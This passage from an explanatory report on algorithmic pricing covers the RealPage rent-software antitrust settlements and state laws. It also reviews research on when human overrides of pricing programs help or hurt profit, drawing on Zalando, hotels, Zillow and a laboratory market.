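RealPage and the landlords deny wrongdoing. Greystar said it had never engaged in anticompetitive practices when the government added it to the suit, according to RISMedia. RealPage says landlords are free to reject its recommendations and that the software recommends cuts as well as increases. After the settlement, its lawyer complained of "a great deal of misinformation" about how the software works and its value to landlords and renters, according to Ars Technica's *Landlords' go-to tool to set rent prices to be gutted*.

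Shared software can also be defended as efficient. A vendor has more data and experience than any one landlord, and can spread the cost of a good model over many clients. Better forecasts can help owners set rents that fill apartments that would otherwise stand empty, which benefits renters too. The government answers that landlords could get any legitimate benefit by less harmful means, without using their competitors' private data.

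### What a vendor would choose for itself

A vendor earns licence fees rather than rent, so the settings that suit it best may not be the ones a cartel would pick. In *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, Harrington and Ortner (2025) worked out what such a vendor would do. In their model, demand varies by district. The vendor's program can distinguish districts with strong demand from those with weak demand. A firm without the program can't, so it charges one price everywhere.

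The running example fits this model if many small firms compete and "the rival's price" means the average price of the other firms. Suppose half the districts have strong demand, so the 12 in the formula becomes 15, and half have weak demand, so it becomes 9. If all firms use programs that can tell the districts apart, the results depend on who designs the programs.

| Design | Price in strong and weak districts | Profit with the program | Profit of a firm that drops it | Most a firm would pay |
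|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm designs its own | 5 and 3 | 34 | 32 | 2 |
| Vendor, average price of 4 | 5.50 and 2.50 | 34.25 | 32 | 2.25 |
| Vendor, average price of 5 | 6.50 and 3.50 | 37.25 | 36.13 | 1.13 |

An average price of 5 raises subscribers' profits, but a firm that cancels gains almost as much because it can undercut everyone else at 4.25. Firms would then pay only half as much for the program. The vendor therefore keeps the average at the competitive price of 4 and makes prices respond more to demand than they would if each firm designed its own program. In this example, the vendor's prices at high and low demand are 3 apart, exactly the same gap as between a cartel's prices of 7.50 and 4.50.

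Subscribers still have reason to override the vendor's recommendations. If every other firm charges 5.50 in strong districts, a subscriber would earn more there by charging about 5.13, and in weak districts it would earn more by charging 2.88 than 2.50. In the model, the vendor deters overrides by threatening to cut off any firm that does not follow the recommendations, which works on firms that care enough about future profit. RealPage allegedly used milder methods for the same purpose.

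The result depends on the vendor's goal. Harrington and Ortner cite other models, including Harrington's own, in which the vendor acts as the firms' agent, maximises their combined profit and does add a markup. The paper discloses that Harrington had worked for a defendant in private litigation over such software. Nobody involved in that litigation funded or reviewed the study.

The theory and the government's case differ most on weak markets. In the model, the vendor recommends lower prices there than independent firms would charge. The government alleges that RealPage's guardrails held rents up in weak markets.

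Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim's study of American apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019 found support for both useful forecasting and coordination. Users of the software cut rents in busts, as a useful forecasting tool should lead them to do. But when the researchers compared models of landlord behaviour, rents were more consistent with users of the same software maximising their joint profit than with each owner maximising its own. They estimated that this coordination added about $25 a month per apartment. The estimate depends on their model of demand and costs, and it mostly reflects older products because their data end before RealPage launched AIRM in 2020.

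### The RealPage decree

In November 2025 the government and RealPage proposed a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. Dixon (2026) reported in Law360 that a federal judge in North Carolina had approved it by 19 May 2026. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the proposed terms, which address most of the disputed features separately.

| Feature | Alleged practice | Proposed decree |
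|---|---|---|
| Competitors' private data at runtime | Current leases and future occupancy | Not allowed, with narrow exceptions |
| Competitors' private data in training | Updated records | At least 12 months old and not from a lease still in force |
| Auto-accept | RealPage's default limits | Limits that each landlord sets |
| Floor and ceiling | Hard floor, soft ceiling | Recommendations may go as far below the floor as above the ceiling |
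| Governor | Passed on increases, held back decreases | The same percentage limit in both directions, which the landlord sets |
| Target number of leases | Lowered when demand was weak | No reduction except rounding |
| Sold-out rule | Competitors' highest rent | The building's own data |
| Refusing a recommendation | Written reasons and review by an advisor | RealPage may not penalise, impede or reward the choice |

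The 12-month rule is based on lease lengths. The most common lease is 12 months, and only about 7% run longer, so the government treats records at least 16 months old as coming from leases that have ended. A model trained on old records could still learn patterns specific to a neighbourhood. RealPage's three existing AIRM models are therefore allowed to distinguish between states but not between smaller areas, and any new model trained on private data must not distinguish between places within the country.

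RealPage may use another owner's records for a new building that has less than two years of its own, if the building's owner has no comparable building and the records come from a different metropolitan area. It may not use the same records for competing owners in one area. RealPage may also keep using some survey data collected before the end of September 2024.

To check compliance, the government can inspect RealPage's code, plain-language descriptions of it, and documents on how the models are trained. A monitor whom the government selects and RealPage pays has the same access and can interview staff. The monitor serves for three years, and the government can extend that term by up to 18 months. The decree lasts seven years unless the government ends it after four.

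These rules return control of several settings to the landlord. Advisors can still recommend values for them, and the experiment by Hillenbrand and colleagues suggests that a few sentences of advice can raise prices. The decree allows landlords to record in the software why their managers overrode a price. A landlord can therefore still review its own staff's overrides, but RealPage can't use such records to discourage overrides.

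The decree also lets one vendor keep supplying the same models to competitors. If landlords' past rents moved together because they used the same software, models trained on those years could learn that pattern and recommend rents that are too high, as software that ignores competitors does in Chen and colleagues' analysis. Access to competitors' published rents, which the decree permits, could help correct this error, but it could also let the software keep raising its recommendations as market rents rise.

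Even a landlord who sets symmetric limits that allow no movement beyond the range never gets a recommendation below the cheapest competitor's published rent. Symmetric limits also hold rents up in a falling market until the range itself moves down, as the earlier table shows.

### Landlords, renters and states

The government has also settled with landlords, and the decrees limit the software they may use. Cortland, the first to settle, may not use competitors' sensitive data to train or run any pricing model, and may use outside pricing software only under a court-appointed monitor, according to RISMedia. Greystar's decree, proposed in August 2025, likewise bars software that uses competitors' private data to set prices.

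The government proposed a decree for Willow Bridge on 6 July 2026. According to the law firm Crowell's summary, it would bar the company from combining private data from properties it manages if they have different owners. A rule about competing firms would not cover this, since one management company often runs neighbouring buildings for competing owners. The rule for Willow Bridge's in-house software is stricter than the one for RealPage, because it bans training on other companies' private data of any age.

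Renters brought their own class action in Tennessee. Monterose (2026) reported in *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* that a judge gave the settlements with landlords final approval in October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*, 41 landlords and management companies will pay $359.9 million, leaving renters about $222 million after lawyers' fees and other deductions, but before administrative costs. The landlords admitted no liability. They also agreed to change their business practices, according to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

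Settlement payments will depend partly on estimated overcharges, which range from 2% to 13% across local markets. On a rent of $2,000, that is roughly $40 to $260 a month, well above Calder-Wang and Kim's average of $25. The estimates are used to divide up the settlement, and no court has found that landlords overcharged by these amounts.

The settlements do not end the litigation. The court's approval dismisses the case only "as to the Settling Defendants" (quoted in Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*), and IBTimes UK reported that the renters' claims against RealPage and the remaining defendants continue. The states that sued alongside the federal government had not joined its settlement with RealPage when it was announced. Albertson, Ensign and colleagues point out in *DOJ's RealPage Settlement* that the states may keep litigating if they find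 the terms too weak. The Kentucky Attorney General filed a separate complaint against RealPage in July 2025.

### Is a recommendation an agreement?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, but it does not forbid a price that a firm chooses alone. When competitors share a vendor, it is hard to tell whether they have agreed on prices, because each signs a contract only with the vendor and may reject any price the vendor recommends.

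Guests at Las Vegas hotels sued several hotel companies and Cendyn, the supplier of the hotels' pricing software. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of their case. Each hotel had bought a service that helped it set prices, and the licences did not oblige the hotels to follow its recommendations. The court found that these agreements did not restrain trade, even if prices rose. The guests' appeal did not rest on any claim that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data, so the decision does not settle whether such pooling would restrain trade.

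A similar suit concerned casino-hotels in Atlantic City, New Jersey. A trial judge dismissed it in 2024, but the Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers New Jersey, revived it in the summer of 2026. Crowell describes the ruling as deepening a split with the Ninth Circuit. The ruling lets the case go forward but does not establish that the hotels colluded. A company that operates in both regions faces a higher risk of a long lawsuit over the same kind of software in the Third Circuit than in the Ninth.

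The government does not accept that landlords' right to refuse a recommended price defeats its case against RealPage. The case rests on two alleged agreements, one to share private data and another to use the software as RealPage designed it, and neither depends on landlords accepting every price. An older decision supports the government's position. In 1960 the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a group of Plymouth car dealers who had agreed on a list price, although they often sold for less. A shared starting price can influence the final price even when every sale is negotiated.

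The difficulty with this argument is that the car dealers had agreed with one another on the list, while landlords and hotels may have chosen the same vendor only because it was the best or the largest. The difference is much smaller if there is evidence that they knew their recommendations drew on competitors' data and expected competitors' recommendations to draw on their own. The government says it has such evidence, including testimony from a Greystar director that she understood the company and its competitors to be pooling their data.

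### State laws

Several states have written their own rules instead of waiting for the courts. They disagree about what makes shared software harmful.

California's law, in force since January 2026, mainly targets coercion. It applies to all industries and covers shared algorithms that use competitors' data. It bans using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, which was already illegal, and separately bans coercing another firm to adopt the algorithm's recommended price. It also makes such cases easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. Courts will have to decide how much pressure amounts to coercion. A contract that requires a firm to accept the recommended price would presumably qualify, but it is much less clear whether a call from an advisor to a manager's superior would.

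Since January 2026, Connecticut has barred landlords from setting rents or occupancy with software that analyses competitors' nonpublic data, whether or not anyone pressed them to follow the software.

New York's law, which took effect in December 2025, targets coordination through software that collects information from several landlords, processes it and recommends rents or lease terms to them. Albertson and colleagues note that the law applies whether the information is public or private and treats violations as a state antitrust offence.

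New Jersey passed two laws in 2026, the FAIR Act and the Fair Price Protection Act. According to Crowell, together they regulate algorithmic rent-setting and surveillance pricing (using personal data to set an individual customer's price).

RealPage's decree would permit a rent tool that collects only the asking rents competing landlords publish, makes recommendations to all of them, and lets a manager refuse with one click. The same tool would break Connecticut's law only if it also used private data, and California's only if someone conspired or used coercion. In New York it could be illegal as described, so a vendor that sells one product nationwide has to switch features off by state or make the whole product comply with the strictest rule.

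## Human approval and override inside one firm

RealPage allegedly made it hard for landlords to refuse a recommended rent. Whether refusals make a firm money is a separate question. Experiments at retailers and records from hotels suggest that when staff correct a program's prices one at a time, some corrections earn a good deal and others lose a good deal. Which prices people correct, and how, matters more than whether they have the right to correct them.

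### What managers know and what they miss

A manager may know things that the program's data do not contain. A fashion buyer can notice that a style is falling out of favour before the sales figures show it, and a hotelier knows when the chef is on leave. Managers can also catch obvious errors, such as a price of one penny.

Managers make errors too. Some overrate their own judgement, while others distrust a program because they cannot see why it chose a price or because it has been wrong before. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if the human alternative is less accurate. Almost all managers are also short of time, which pushes them towards simple prices, such as one price for every market.

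Suppose a firm with no costs sells a coat in two countries. Forecast sales at a price of p are 20 − 2p coats in one country and 28 − 2p in the other, so the pricing program charges 5 and 7. A manager then learns that the coat is going out of fashion and that demand in both countries will be lower than forecast. She knows exactly how much lower, but she has time to set only one price for both countries.

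| Fewer coats sold in each country | Profit at the program's prices | Profit at the manager's single price | Profit if she corrects the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 148 | 144 | 148 |
| 2 | 124 | 121 | 125 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 104 |
| 6 | 76 | 81 | 85 |

The single price costs her 4 in every row. The loss from the program's uncorrected forecast grows as demand falls further, so overriding the program is better only when demand has fallen by more than 4 coats in each country. Correcting the forecast and letting the program work out both prices is never worse than overriding it or leaving it alone, but few pricing systems make that as easy as typing in a new price.

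### How Zalando sets its discounts

Zalando's managers face this trade-off every week. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes the retailer's process and two experiments that tested it. Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando, which gave them access outsiders rarely get.

Every product starts at full price. At some point a program takes over, sets a discount between 0% and 70%, and recalculates it each week for each country. A forecast estimates the week's sales at 15 possible discounts. An optimiser then picks the discounts that should earn the most profit from the available stock while meeting a revenue target. Guardrails cap the discount and limit how far a price may move from one week to the next, because forecasts are least reliable at prices far from those the firm has tried.

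After this calculation, category managers can see the program's prices and propose others. Each is responsible for a small part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, and an average category has about 39,000 products. Their changes can only lower a price, and each new discount applies in every country where Zalando sells the product. Pricing managers then approve or reject the proposals country by country, in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check only whether the total amount of discounting fits the country's budget and do not review individual prices.

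Overrides covered about 7% of daily prices and brought in about 15% of revenue but only 7% of profit. Overridden sales therefore earned less than half as much profit per euro as other sales. That alone doesn't show that the managers were wrong to override, since they tend to discount products that are selling badly.

### What happened when Zalando blocked the overrides

To find out what the overrides achieved, the researchers blocked some of them at random. They began with a 15-day pilot on the overrides that looked worst. They used the firm's forecasting tools to predict the profit margin at the program's price and at the manager's price, then ranked the overrides by the difference. The pilot covered the bottom half of this ranking, 32,897 products in 12 countries. The researchers randomised whole groups of similar products, so that shoppers switching between similar coats would distort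 the comparison less. The category managers did not know about the experiment.

The larger experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked every override, regardless of its ranking. Managers had proposed and received approval for overrides on about 7% of the product listings in these countries. The table shows the effect of blocking on those listings.

| Overrides blocked | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
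|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, worst-ranked half | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Larger experiment, all | −39% | −38% | −13% (uncertain) |
| Larger experiment, better-ranked half | −50% | −51% | −32% |
| Larger experiment, worse-ranked half | −27% | −21% | +11% (uncertain) |

Blocking raised prices by roughly a third in the pilot and by about 15% in the larger experiment, with similar increases in the better and worse halves. The two figures marked as uncertain are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Across all products, including those nobody had overridden, blocking had no clear effect on revenue or profit.

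The pilot's 237% rise in profit is less impressive than it looks because the managers had been selling the overridden products at about cost, and even a small improvement on a profit near zero can be a large percentage. Suppose these products brought in €100 from 100 units with the overrides and would have brought in €40 from 35 units without them. Blocking the overrides raises profit only if the 65 unsold units would have cost more than €60 to supply, or about 92 cents each against a selling price of €1. In the worse-ranked half of the larger experiment, which came from the same part of the ranking, blocking raised profit by only 11%.

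Both experiments also ended within about two weeks. A winter coat that doesn't sell in that time may need a deeper discount in the spring, which the measured profit leaves out, so blocking probably looks somewhat better in these figures than it would over a season.

The overrides did badly partly because they set a single price for all countries. When the researchers blocked overrides, discounts for the same product differed more between countries, as intended. Category managers also seemed to distrust the program. In interviews, they said they sometimes intervened because they could not see how it had arrived at a price.

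### Predicting which overrides will pay

The ranking used only information that Zalando had before any price changed, and it separated good overrides from bad ones fairly well. In the larger experiment, blocking the better-ranked half of overrides cut profit on those products by about a third. In the pilot, blocking the better-ranked overrides gained 58% less than blocking the very worst.

A forecast can favour a manager's price over the program's, even though the program also used a forecast to choose its price. Huelden and colleagues attribute this to the guardrails, which limit the optimiser's discounts and weekly changes but which a category manager may exceed. When the forecast favours a discount beyond the limit and a person who knows the product independently proposes it, the firm has two reasons to think that the limit is too tight in this case.

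A firm could use the ranking as a filter that approves the overrides predicted to do well and either blocks the rest or returns them to the manager with a question. Huelden and colleagues recommend something like this and note that Zalando already had the tools for it, but they did not run the filter as a permanent rule. Managers who know that a forecast will be used to screen their proposals may start proposing only overrides that it will rate highly, which would make their own knowledge less useful.

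The filter also underrates a manager's override when she is right because of something the forecast does not take into account. The pilot suggests that such cases were uncommon in the bottom half of Zalando's ranking, because blocking that half raised profit overall. They could be more common at a firm with a weaker forecast, or in an unusual week. A sensible version of the filter would let a manager insist on a few blocked overrides each week and record how they turn out.

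### Hotel managers who rarely change a price

At Zalando, the program's price takes effect unless somebody intervenes. In many smaller businesses, the price doesn't change until somebody accepts a recommendation, and the main problem may be that nobody gets round to doing so.

Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied nine hotels that buy price recommendations from an outside company. The hotels are family-run, with about 50 rooms each, and their managers spend a small part of the week on pricing. The software recommends a price for every combination of room and arrival date. The manager can accept it with one click or open another screen to type in a different price. The data cover about 14 months and almost 6 million daily prices.

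The recommendation for a given room and date changed about once a week, while the hotel's price changed about once every 35 days. Managers mostly ignored small changes. The chance that a manager would change the price on a given day was under 1% if the recommendation had not moved since the last update, and over 11% if it had moved by more than 10%. When managers changed the price, they copied the recommendation exactly about 84% of the time, and 95% after a move of more than 10%.

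Ignoring small changes can be reasonable. In the running example, with the rival at 4, a price that is e away from the best one reduces the seller's profit by 2e², so an error of 0.1 costs 0.02 and an error of 1 costs 2. If checking and changing a price takes effort worth 0.5 to the manager, it is worthwhile only when the price is off by more than 0.5. The software makes no such effort, so the company that runs it would like the manager to act on much smaller errors.

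This difference gives the company a reason to exaggerate. If its software calculates that a price should rise by 0.45 and recommends that amount, the manager would not bother with the change, and the hotel would lose about 0.41. If the software instead recommends a rise of 0.54 and the manager copies it, the price ends up 0.09 too high, and the hotel loses less than 0.02. The company gains from the exaggeration as long as the manager takes it at face value.

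Managers seem to have learned to discount the software's recommendations. When they typed in their own price, a recommended change of 1% went with an actual change of only about 0.72%. Garcia and colleagues built a model in which managers correctly expect exaggerated recommendations and adjust for them. The company providing the recommendations exaggerates anyway, because managers would discount an honest recommendation too and update prices too rarely. From the hotels' data, they estimated that recommended changes were about 1.2 times as large as the changes the software had actually calculated. The exaggeration ranged from under 10% at one hotel to 50% or more at another. The 0.72% figure is lower than this exaggeration alone would produce, because managers take the trouble to type in a price mainly when their own information contradicts the recommendation.

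Nobody saw the software's internal calculation, so the exaggeration is inferred from how managers behaved. Managers who simply distrust the software would also change their prices by less than it recommends. Garcia and colleagues considered several other explanations and found that none matched the full pattern. In particular, managers copied large recommendations more often than small ones, whereas distrustful managers should do the reverse.

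### What the hotels would gain by letting go

Garcia and colleagues used their model to estimate what would happen if the software set every price. They measured the profit a hotel loses by not charging the best price, and compared it with the loss from never changing a price.

| Arrangement | Reduction in the loss from mispricing |
|---|---|
| Manager decides, with recommendations | 1% to 2% |
| Software sets every price | 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel |

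These figures are shares of the loss from mispricing, which may be a small part of a hotel's profit. They come from a simulation, since no hotel in the study handed over control of its prices. The model assumes that the company cares only about the hotel's profit, and the researchers chose hotels that had no neighbour using the same service. The results therefore provide little evidence about software that serves neighbouring hotels that compete with each other.

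In the model, the software knows some of the reasons the best price moves, and full delegation removes exactly the share of the loss that this information accounts for. The second row therefore means that at one hotel the software knew only about 4% of what moved the best price. The manager knew the rest, or could have found it out, but seldom had the time. About 80% of the gain from delegation comes from changing prices more often, and the rest comes equally from dropping the exaggeration and from sparing the manager the work.

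In the model, a manager who has good information and can easily act on it does better with recommendations than with delegation. Garcia and colleagues mention that some pricing companies offer to accept price changes automatically within a set range and require the manager's approval outside it. This would capture most of the benefit of frequent changes and save the manager's attention for the large ones.

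Lack of time also affects pricing decisions in other trades. According to Garcia and colleagues, Felipe Caro and Anna Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that the number of prices a sales manager at a large fashion retailer had to set strongly affected whether the manager followed the program's recommendations. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* reports that when a pharmacy chain gave local managers the right to set prices, they did not use it for two months, and then tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive. The chain's experiment concerned discretion in general rather than corrections to an algorithm, but a firm that relies on overrides as a safeguard should check that staff use them.

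### Correcting the forecast instead of the decision

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha (2020) tested what happened when merchants at a car parts retailer could overrule a decision tool. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining products.

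The split fits Chen and colleagues' analysis of price caps, in which a human limit helps while the software has few records and hurts once it has many. A merchant who has launched dozens of similar parts may know more about a new part than can be learned from its short sales history, but has little to add about an old part with years of records.

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, then tested a different intervention at a spare-parts chain, in which merchants could change the sales forecast that went into an inventory program but the program still made the final decision. Profitability rose by 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the program. The benefit depended on the product's margin, its age and its supplier's size. More accurate forecasts did not always increase profit, so a firm that judges its merchants by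 forecast accuracy may reward the wrong corrections.

Comparing −5.77% with +4.92% gives only loose support for having people correct inputs rather than outputs, because the experiments differed in more than the point at which the merchants stepped in. The later experiment also concerned stock levels, so it applies to prices only by analogy. The reasoning does carry over, however. A Zalando category manager who knows that a trend is fading could enter a lower forecast, and the program would then choose a separate discount for each country, so she would not have to impose a uniform price.

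Firms can also build staff knowledge into the program itself. Yael Karlinsky-Shichor and Oded Netzer built an automated version of the salespeople at a business-to-business firm by modelling their past pricing decisions. Huelden and colleagues report that its recommendations raised profit in a field experiment. The model adds no knowledge that the salespeople lack, but it applies the same judgement to every quote.

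Columbia Business School describes a study of a lender whose local staff could depart from its list prices. Their discretion raised profit compared with the list, but prices optimised centrally for each market could have raised it by up to a further 27%. This figure is an estimate, because the lender never charged the optimised prices. The result may explain why studies of discretion disagree, since prices set by staff can be more profitable than a crude price list but less profitable than prices from a good model.

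### How an override changes what the program learns

All these comparisons measure the profit from the overridden price itself, but an override also affects later prices, because the program learns from the sales that follow it. Maxime Cohen, Liting Chen, Sentao Miao and Yining Wang analyse this effect in a model summarised in *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) by CRA, a consulting firm with which Cohen works. In the model, a program recommends prices, a manager accepts or replaces them, and the program updates its recommendations from the resulting demand.

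An override can help in the same way as a wider price range. As before, the rival stays at 4, and seller 1 sells 16 − 2p units, give or take about 2. The program has settled on the best price, 4, and would charge it for 100 rounds. Suppose a manager replaces the price in 10 of those rounds.

| Manager's price in 10 rounds | Standard error of the estimated effect of price on sales (true effect: 2) | Profit given up over 100 rounds, out of 3,200 |
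|---|---|---|
| 4.20 | 3.33 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 20 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 80 |

The program learns nothing useful from a manager who nearly agrees with it. Strong disagreement teaches it more but gives up more profit. Under the researchers' main condition, the mixed system beats both the program alone and the manager alone only if the manager's judgement differs enough from the program's to improve learning, but is not so biased that the lost profit outweighs that improvement.

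A program can deliberately vary its own prices, so the manager's changes have to be better than random ones. They are if they tend to move the price in the right direction. For example, if the program is stuck at 5 and the manager charges 4, the firm earns 2 more in that round and learns how customers respond to a lower price.

When a pricing program is new, it has little data, and overriding it with an unusual price is useful mainly for the information this provides. Later, one more observation barely changes the program's estimates, so an override is worth making only if the program has set the wrong price. Firms often do the opposite, leaving a new system alone for a trial period before letting staff adjust it. The case for early overrides comes from a theoretical model, and it would be weaker for a firm that can train its program on years of varied past prices.

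Overrides can also mislead a program, most easily when the manager is right. Suppose she knows that a concert will raise demand by 4 units, so she charges 5 on concert days, the best price for those days, and sells 10 units. On ordinary days the program charges 4 and sells 8. If the log contains only prices and sales, raising the price by 1 appears to sell 2 more units. A program that sets prices on that basis will keep raising them until it reaches the price ceiling. The log has to record the reason for each override so that the program compares concert days only with other concert days.

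When a hotel manager takes several days to act on a recommendation, the old price stays in place for reasons that have little to do with demand. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations*, an earlier paper by the three economists who studied the hotels, uses these delays to estimate how strongly bookings respond to price.

Approval has a similar effect on learning. *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) models a program for holiday lets whose owner must approve each price. Given the circumstances x, such as the season, the owner accepts the recommendation with probability p(x) and otherwise charges a price of her own. If p(x) is 1, she delegates pricing fully, and if it is 0, the program has no influence. If she rejects every recommendation above $200 in August, neither she nor the program gets data on what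 August guests would pay above $200.

In the same model, the price is the product of three parts: the going rate for comparable rentals, a multiplier that a language model sets about once a month from reviews and location, and a daily adjustment for demand. If these are $100, 1.10 and 1.10, the price is $121. If the owner charges $110 instead, her price doesn't show whether she thinks the flat is less attractive than the language model estimated or expects a quieter week. The program could find out by asking her one question when she overrides the price.

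### Zillow's home-buying business

In 2021 the American property website Zillow closed Zillow Offers, a business that bought homes at prices based on an algorithm, renovated them and resold them. The company had written down the value of its unsold homes by $304 million in one quarter. People often cite the case as a warning about automated pricing, and according to one account, Zillow had reduced its staff's power to change the algorithm's prices.

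The reporting better supports a different account, in which the mistake was people's decision to override the algorithm. *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (Parker and Putzier, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that managers decided the business was buying too slowly and started a plan called Project Ketchup, which staff took as a pun on catching up with the rival Opendoor. Under the plan, Zillow offered prices well above the market value estimated by both its algorithm and its analysts. In a lawsuit filing published by Kessler Topaz (2026), shareholders similarly allege that executives thought the model's prices were too low to meet their volume targets and added "overlays" to them, while telling investors that the model had improved.

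An overlay changes every price at once, unlike the overrides at Zalando or the hotels. It is a strategic setting, and the people who set it had a volume target. The analysts may have kept their right to correct individual prices, but that would have done little to counter an instruction to pay more for everything.

Offers that are too high do extra damage because sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose that half of a firm's offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low, and that owners accept all the high offers and a fifth of the low ones. The firm buys 60% of the homes and overpays by 3.3% on average, although its offers are right on average. Now suppose the firm adds 5% to every offer, so that half are 10% too high and half are about right. If owners accept all of the high offers and half of the others, the firm buys 75% of the homes and overpays by 6.7% on average.

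The acceptance rates in this invented example are close to those reported in the press. Inman (2021) reported an employee's claim, first made to Business Insider, that Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, although executives had wanted 50% to 60%. Zillow bought 4,162 homes in all of 2020 and about 15,000 in the first nine months of 2021. According to Fortune (2021), Bank of America found that Zillow listed a sample of its homes at 5% above what it had paid, then cut the asking prices by about 6% on average.

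This evidence cannot settle how much the overlays contributed. The inside accounts come from unnamed staff and from shareholders who are suing the company. House prices had been rising unusually fast, contractors were scarce, and Fortune noted when the business closed that the cause was still unclear. The algorithm might have overpaid without the overlays too. The case is therefore poor evidence on whether more or fewer staff overrides would have saved Zillow.

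The acceptance rate is the most useful detail, because Zillow could see it every day without knowing the true value of any home. The employee complained that when the rate was 74%, "No one pumped the brakes." A firm that buys at algorithmic prices can set in advance an acceptance rate above which purchases stop until a named person restarts them.

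## Human override and competition between firms

An override that lowers a firm's profit can still benefit its customers. When Zalando's category managers marked products down to about cost, the firm gave up profit and shoppers paid less. Overrides can also change what rivals charge, which affects customers who never buy from the firm.

That effect can work in either direction. The slow seller in the running example charges 6 only as long as it expects its faster rival to keep matching. A manager with the right to override could drop the matching rule at any time, which weakens the rival's commitment to matching.

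But a person can also restore a high price that the programs have lost. Suppose two matching programs have dropped from 6 to 5 and stay there because each raises its price only after the other does. A manager at seller 1 overrides her program and charges 6. She earns 30 in that round instead of 35, and seller 2, still at 5, earns 40. In the next round, seller 2's program matches her. If she has kept her price at 6 until then, both sellers stay there and earn 36 each, and customers pay more from then on. She recovers her loss within five rounds.

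### A laboratory market with and without override

Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, studied what happens to prices when people can choose whether to use a pricing program. They recruited 300 people, mostly students, at laboratories in Düsseldorf and Potsdam. Each person competed with one rival to sell the same product to 60 simulated buyers. Each buyer bought one unit from the cheaper seller if that seller charged 4 or less, and sellers with equal prices split the buyers. Prices were whole numbers from 0 to 5, and sellers had no costs.

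The sellers' joint profit is highest when both charge 4, which earns each of them 120 per round. If one seller cuts to 3, that seller earns 180 and the other earns nothing. Prices of 0, 1 and 2 are all competitive. If both sellers charge 2, for example, each earns 60, and a seller who cuts to 1 also earns 60. Each person played five games, and after every round a game had a 95% chance of continuing. The researchers re-paired the players between games.

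The pricing program was a Q-learner that had developed its strategy by playing against other programs and did not learn during the experiment. It charged 4 if both sellers had charged 4 or both had charged 1 in the previous round, and 1 otherwise. A price cut therefore led to one round of punishment, as long as both sellers charged 1 in that round. Undercutting the program once earned 180 and then 30, or 210 in total, while charging 4 in both rounds earned 240.

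One group of 100 players set every price themselves. A second group could hand all their prices to the program for a whole game, with no override. A third could receive the program's recommendations, pre-filled on the screen, and replace them in any round. Before each game, players in the last two groups saw average profits from an earlier experiment with the same program. When both sellers used it, each had earned about 2,120, and when neither did, each had earned 1,313. When only one seller used it, the user had earned 1,190 and the non-user 1,577. On these figures, using the program is more profitable if the rival is more than about 18% likely to use it too.

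| Group | Used the program (first and last game) | Average market price (first and last game) |
|---|---|---|
| No program | – | 2.52 and 3.12 |
| Full delegation | 70% and 47% | 3.16 and 2.72 |
| Recommendations with override | 86% and 77% | 2.09 and 2.22 |

More people used the program when they could override it, which fits a 2018 finding by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its output. Yet by the last game, the market price, which is the lower of the two sellers' prices, was highest in the group with no program. The gap between this group and the group with recommendations is large and statistically significant in different tests. The gap between the no-program group and the full-delegation group is less certain, because it is significant in the researchers' regression but not in a simpler comparison of group averages.

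### How the players brought prices down

When both sellers delegated fully, the price was always 4. After the first game, both did so in only about a quarter of pairs, and in about half of all pairs a program faced a person. In 44 of 127 mixed pairs, the person followed a cycle of charging 3 against the program's 4, then charging 1 together with the program to end the punishment, and then undercutting it again. This cycle earns the person an average of 105 a round, less than the 120 from always charging 4, but it leaves the program's owner with only 15. In practice, owners who met it earned about 21 a round, compared with 90 in other mixed pairs.

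Normann and colleagues conclude that many players cared more about beating the rival than about their own earnings. Acting on this preference cost them little, since 15 points were worth about 11 euro cents. A real manager would lose more money this way, but might still do it if their bonus depended on market share.

The cycle also discouraged people from using the program. On average, sellers earned more by delegating, whatever the rival did, but in the first game 59% of those who delegated and faced a human rival earned less than people typically earned when playing each other without the program. Pairs in which neither seller delegated also set lower prices than the group that had no program. One likely reason is that people often opened a game with a price cut to find out whether the rival was a program, which made cooperation harder if the rival was another person.

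In the group with recommendations, most pairs had the program on both sides, but the price in those pairs averaged only about 2.50, compared with 4 under full delegation. This difference is the clearest measure of the effect of overrides, although the people who chose to delegate fully may have been more cooperative to begin with.

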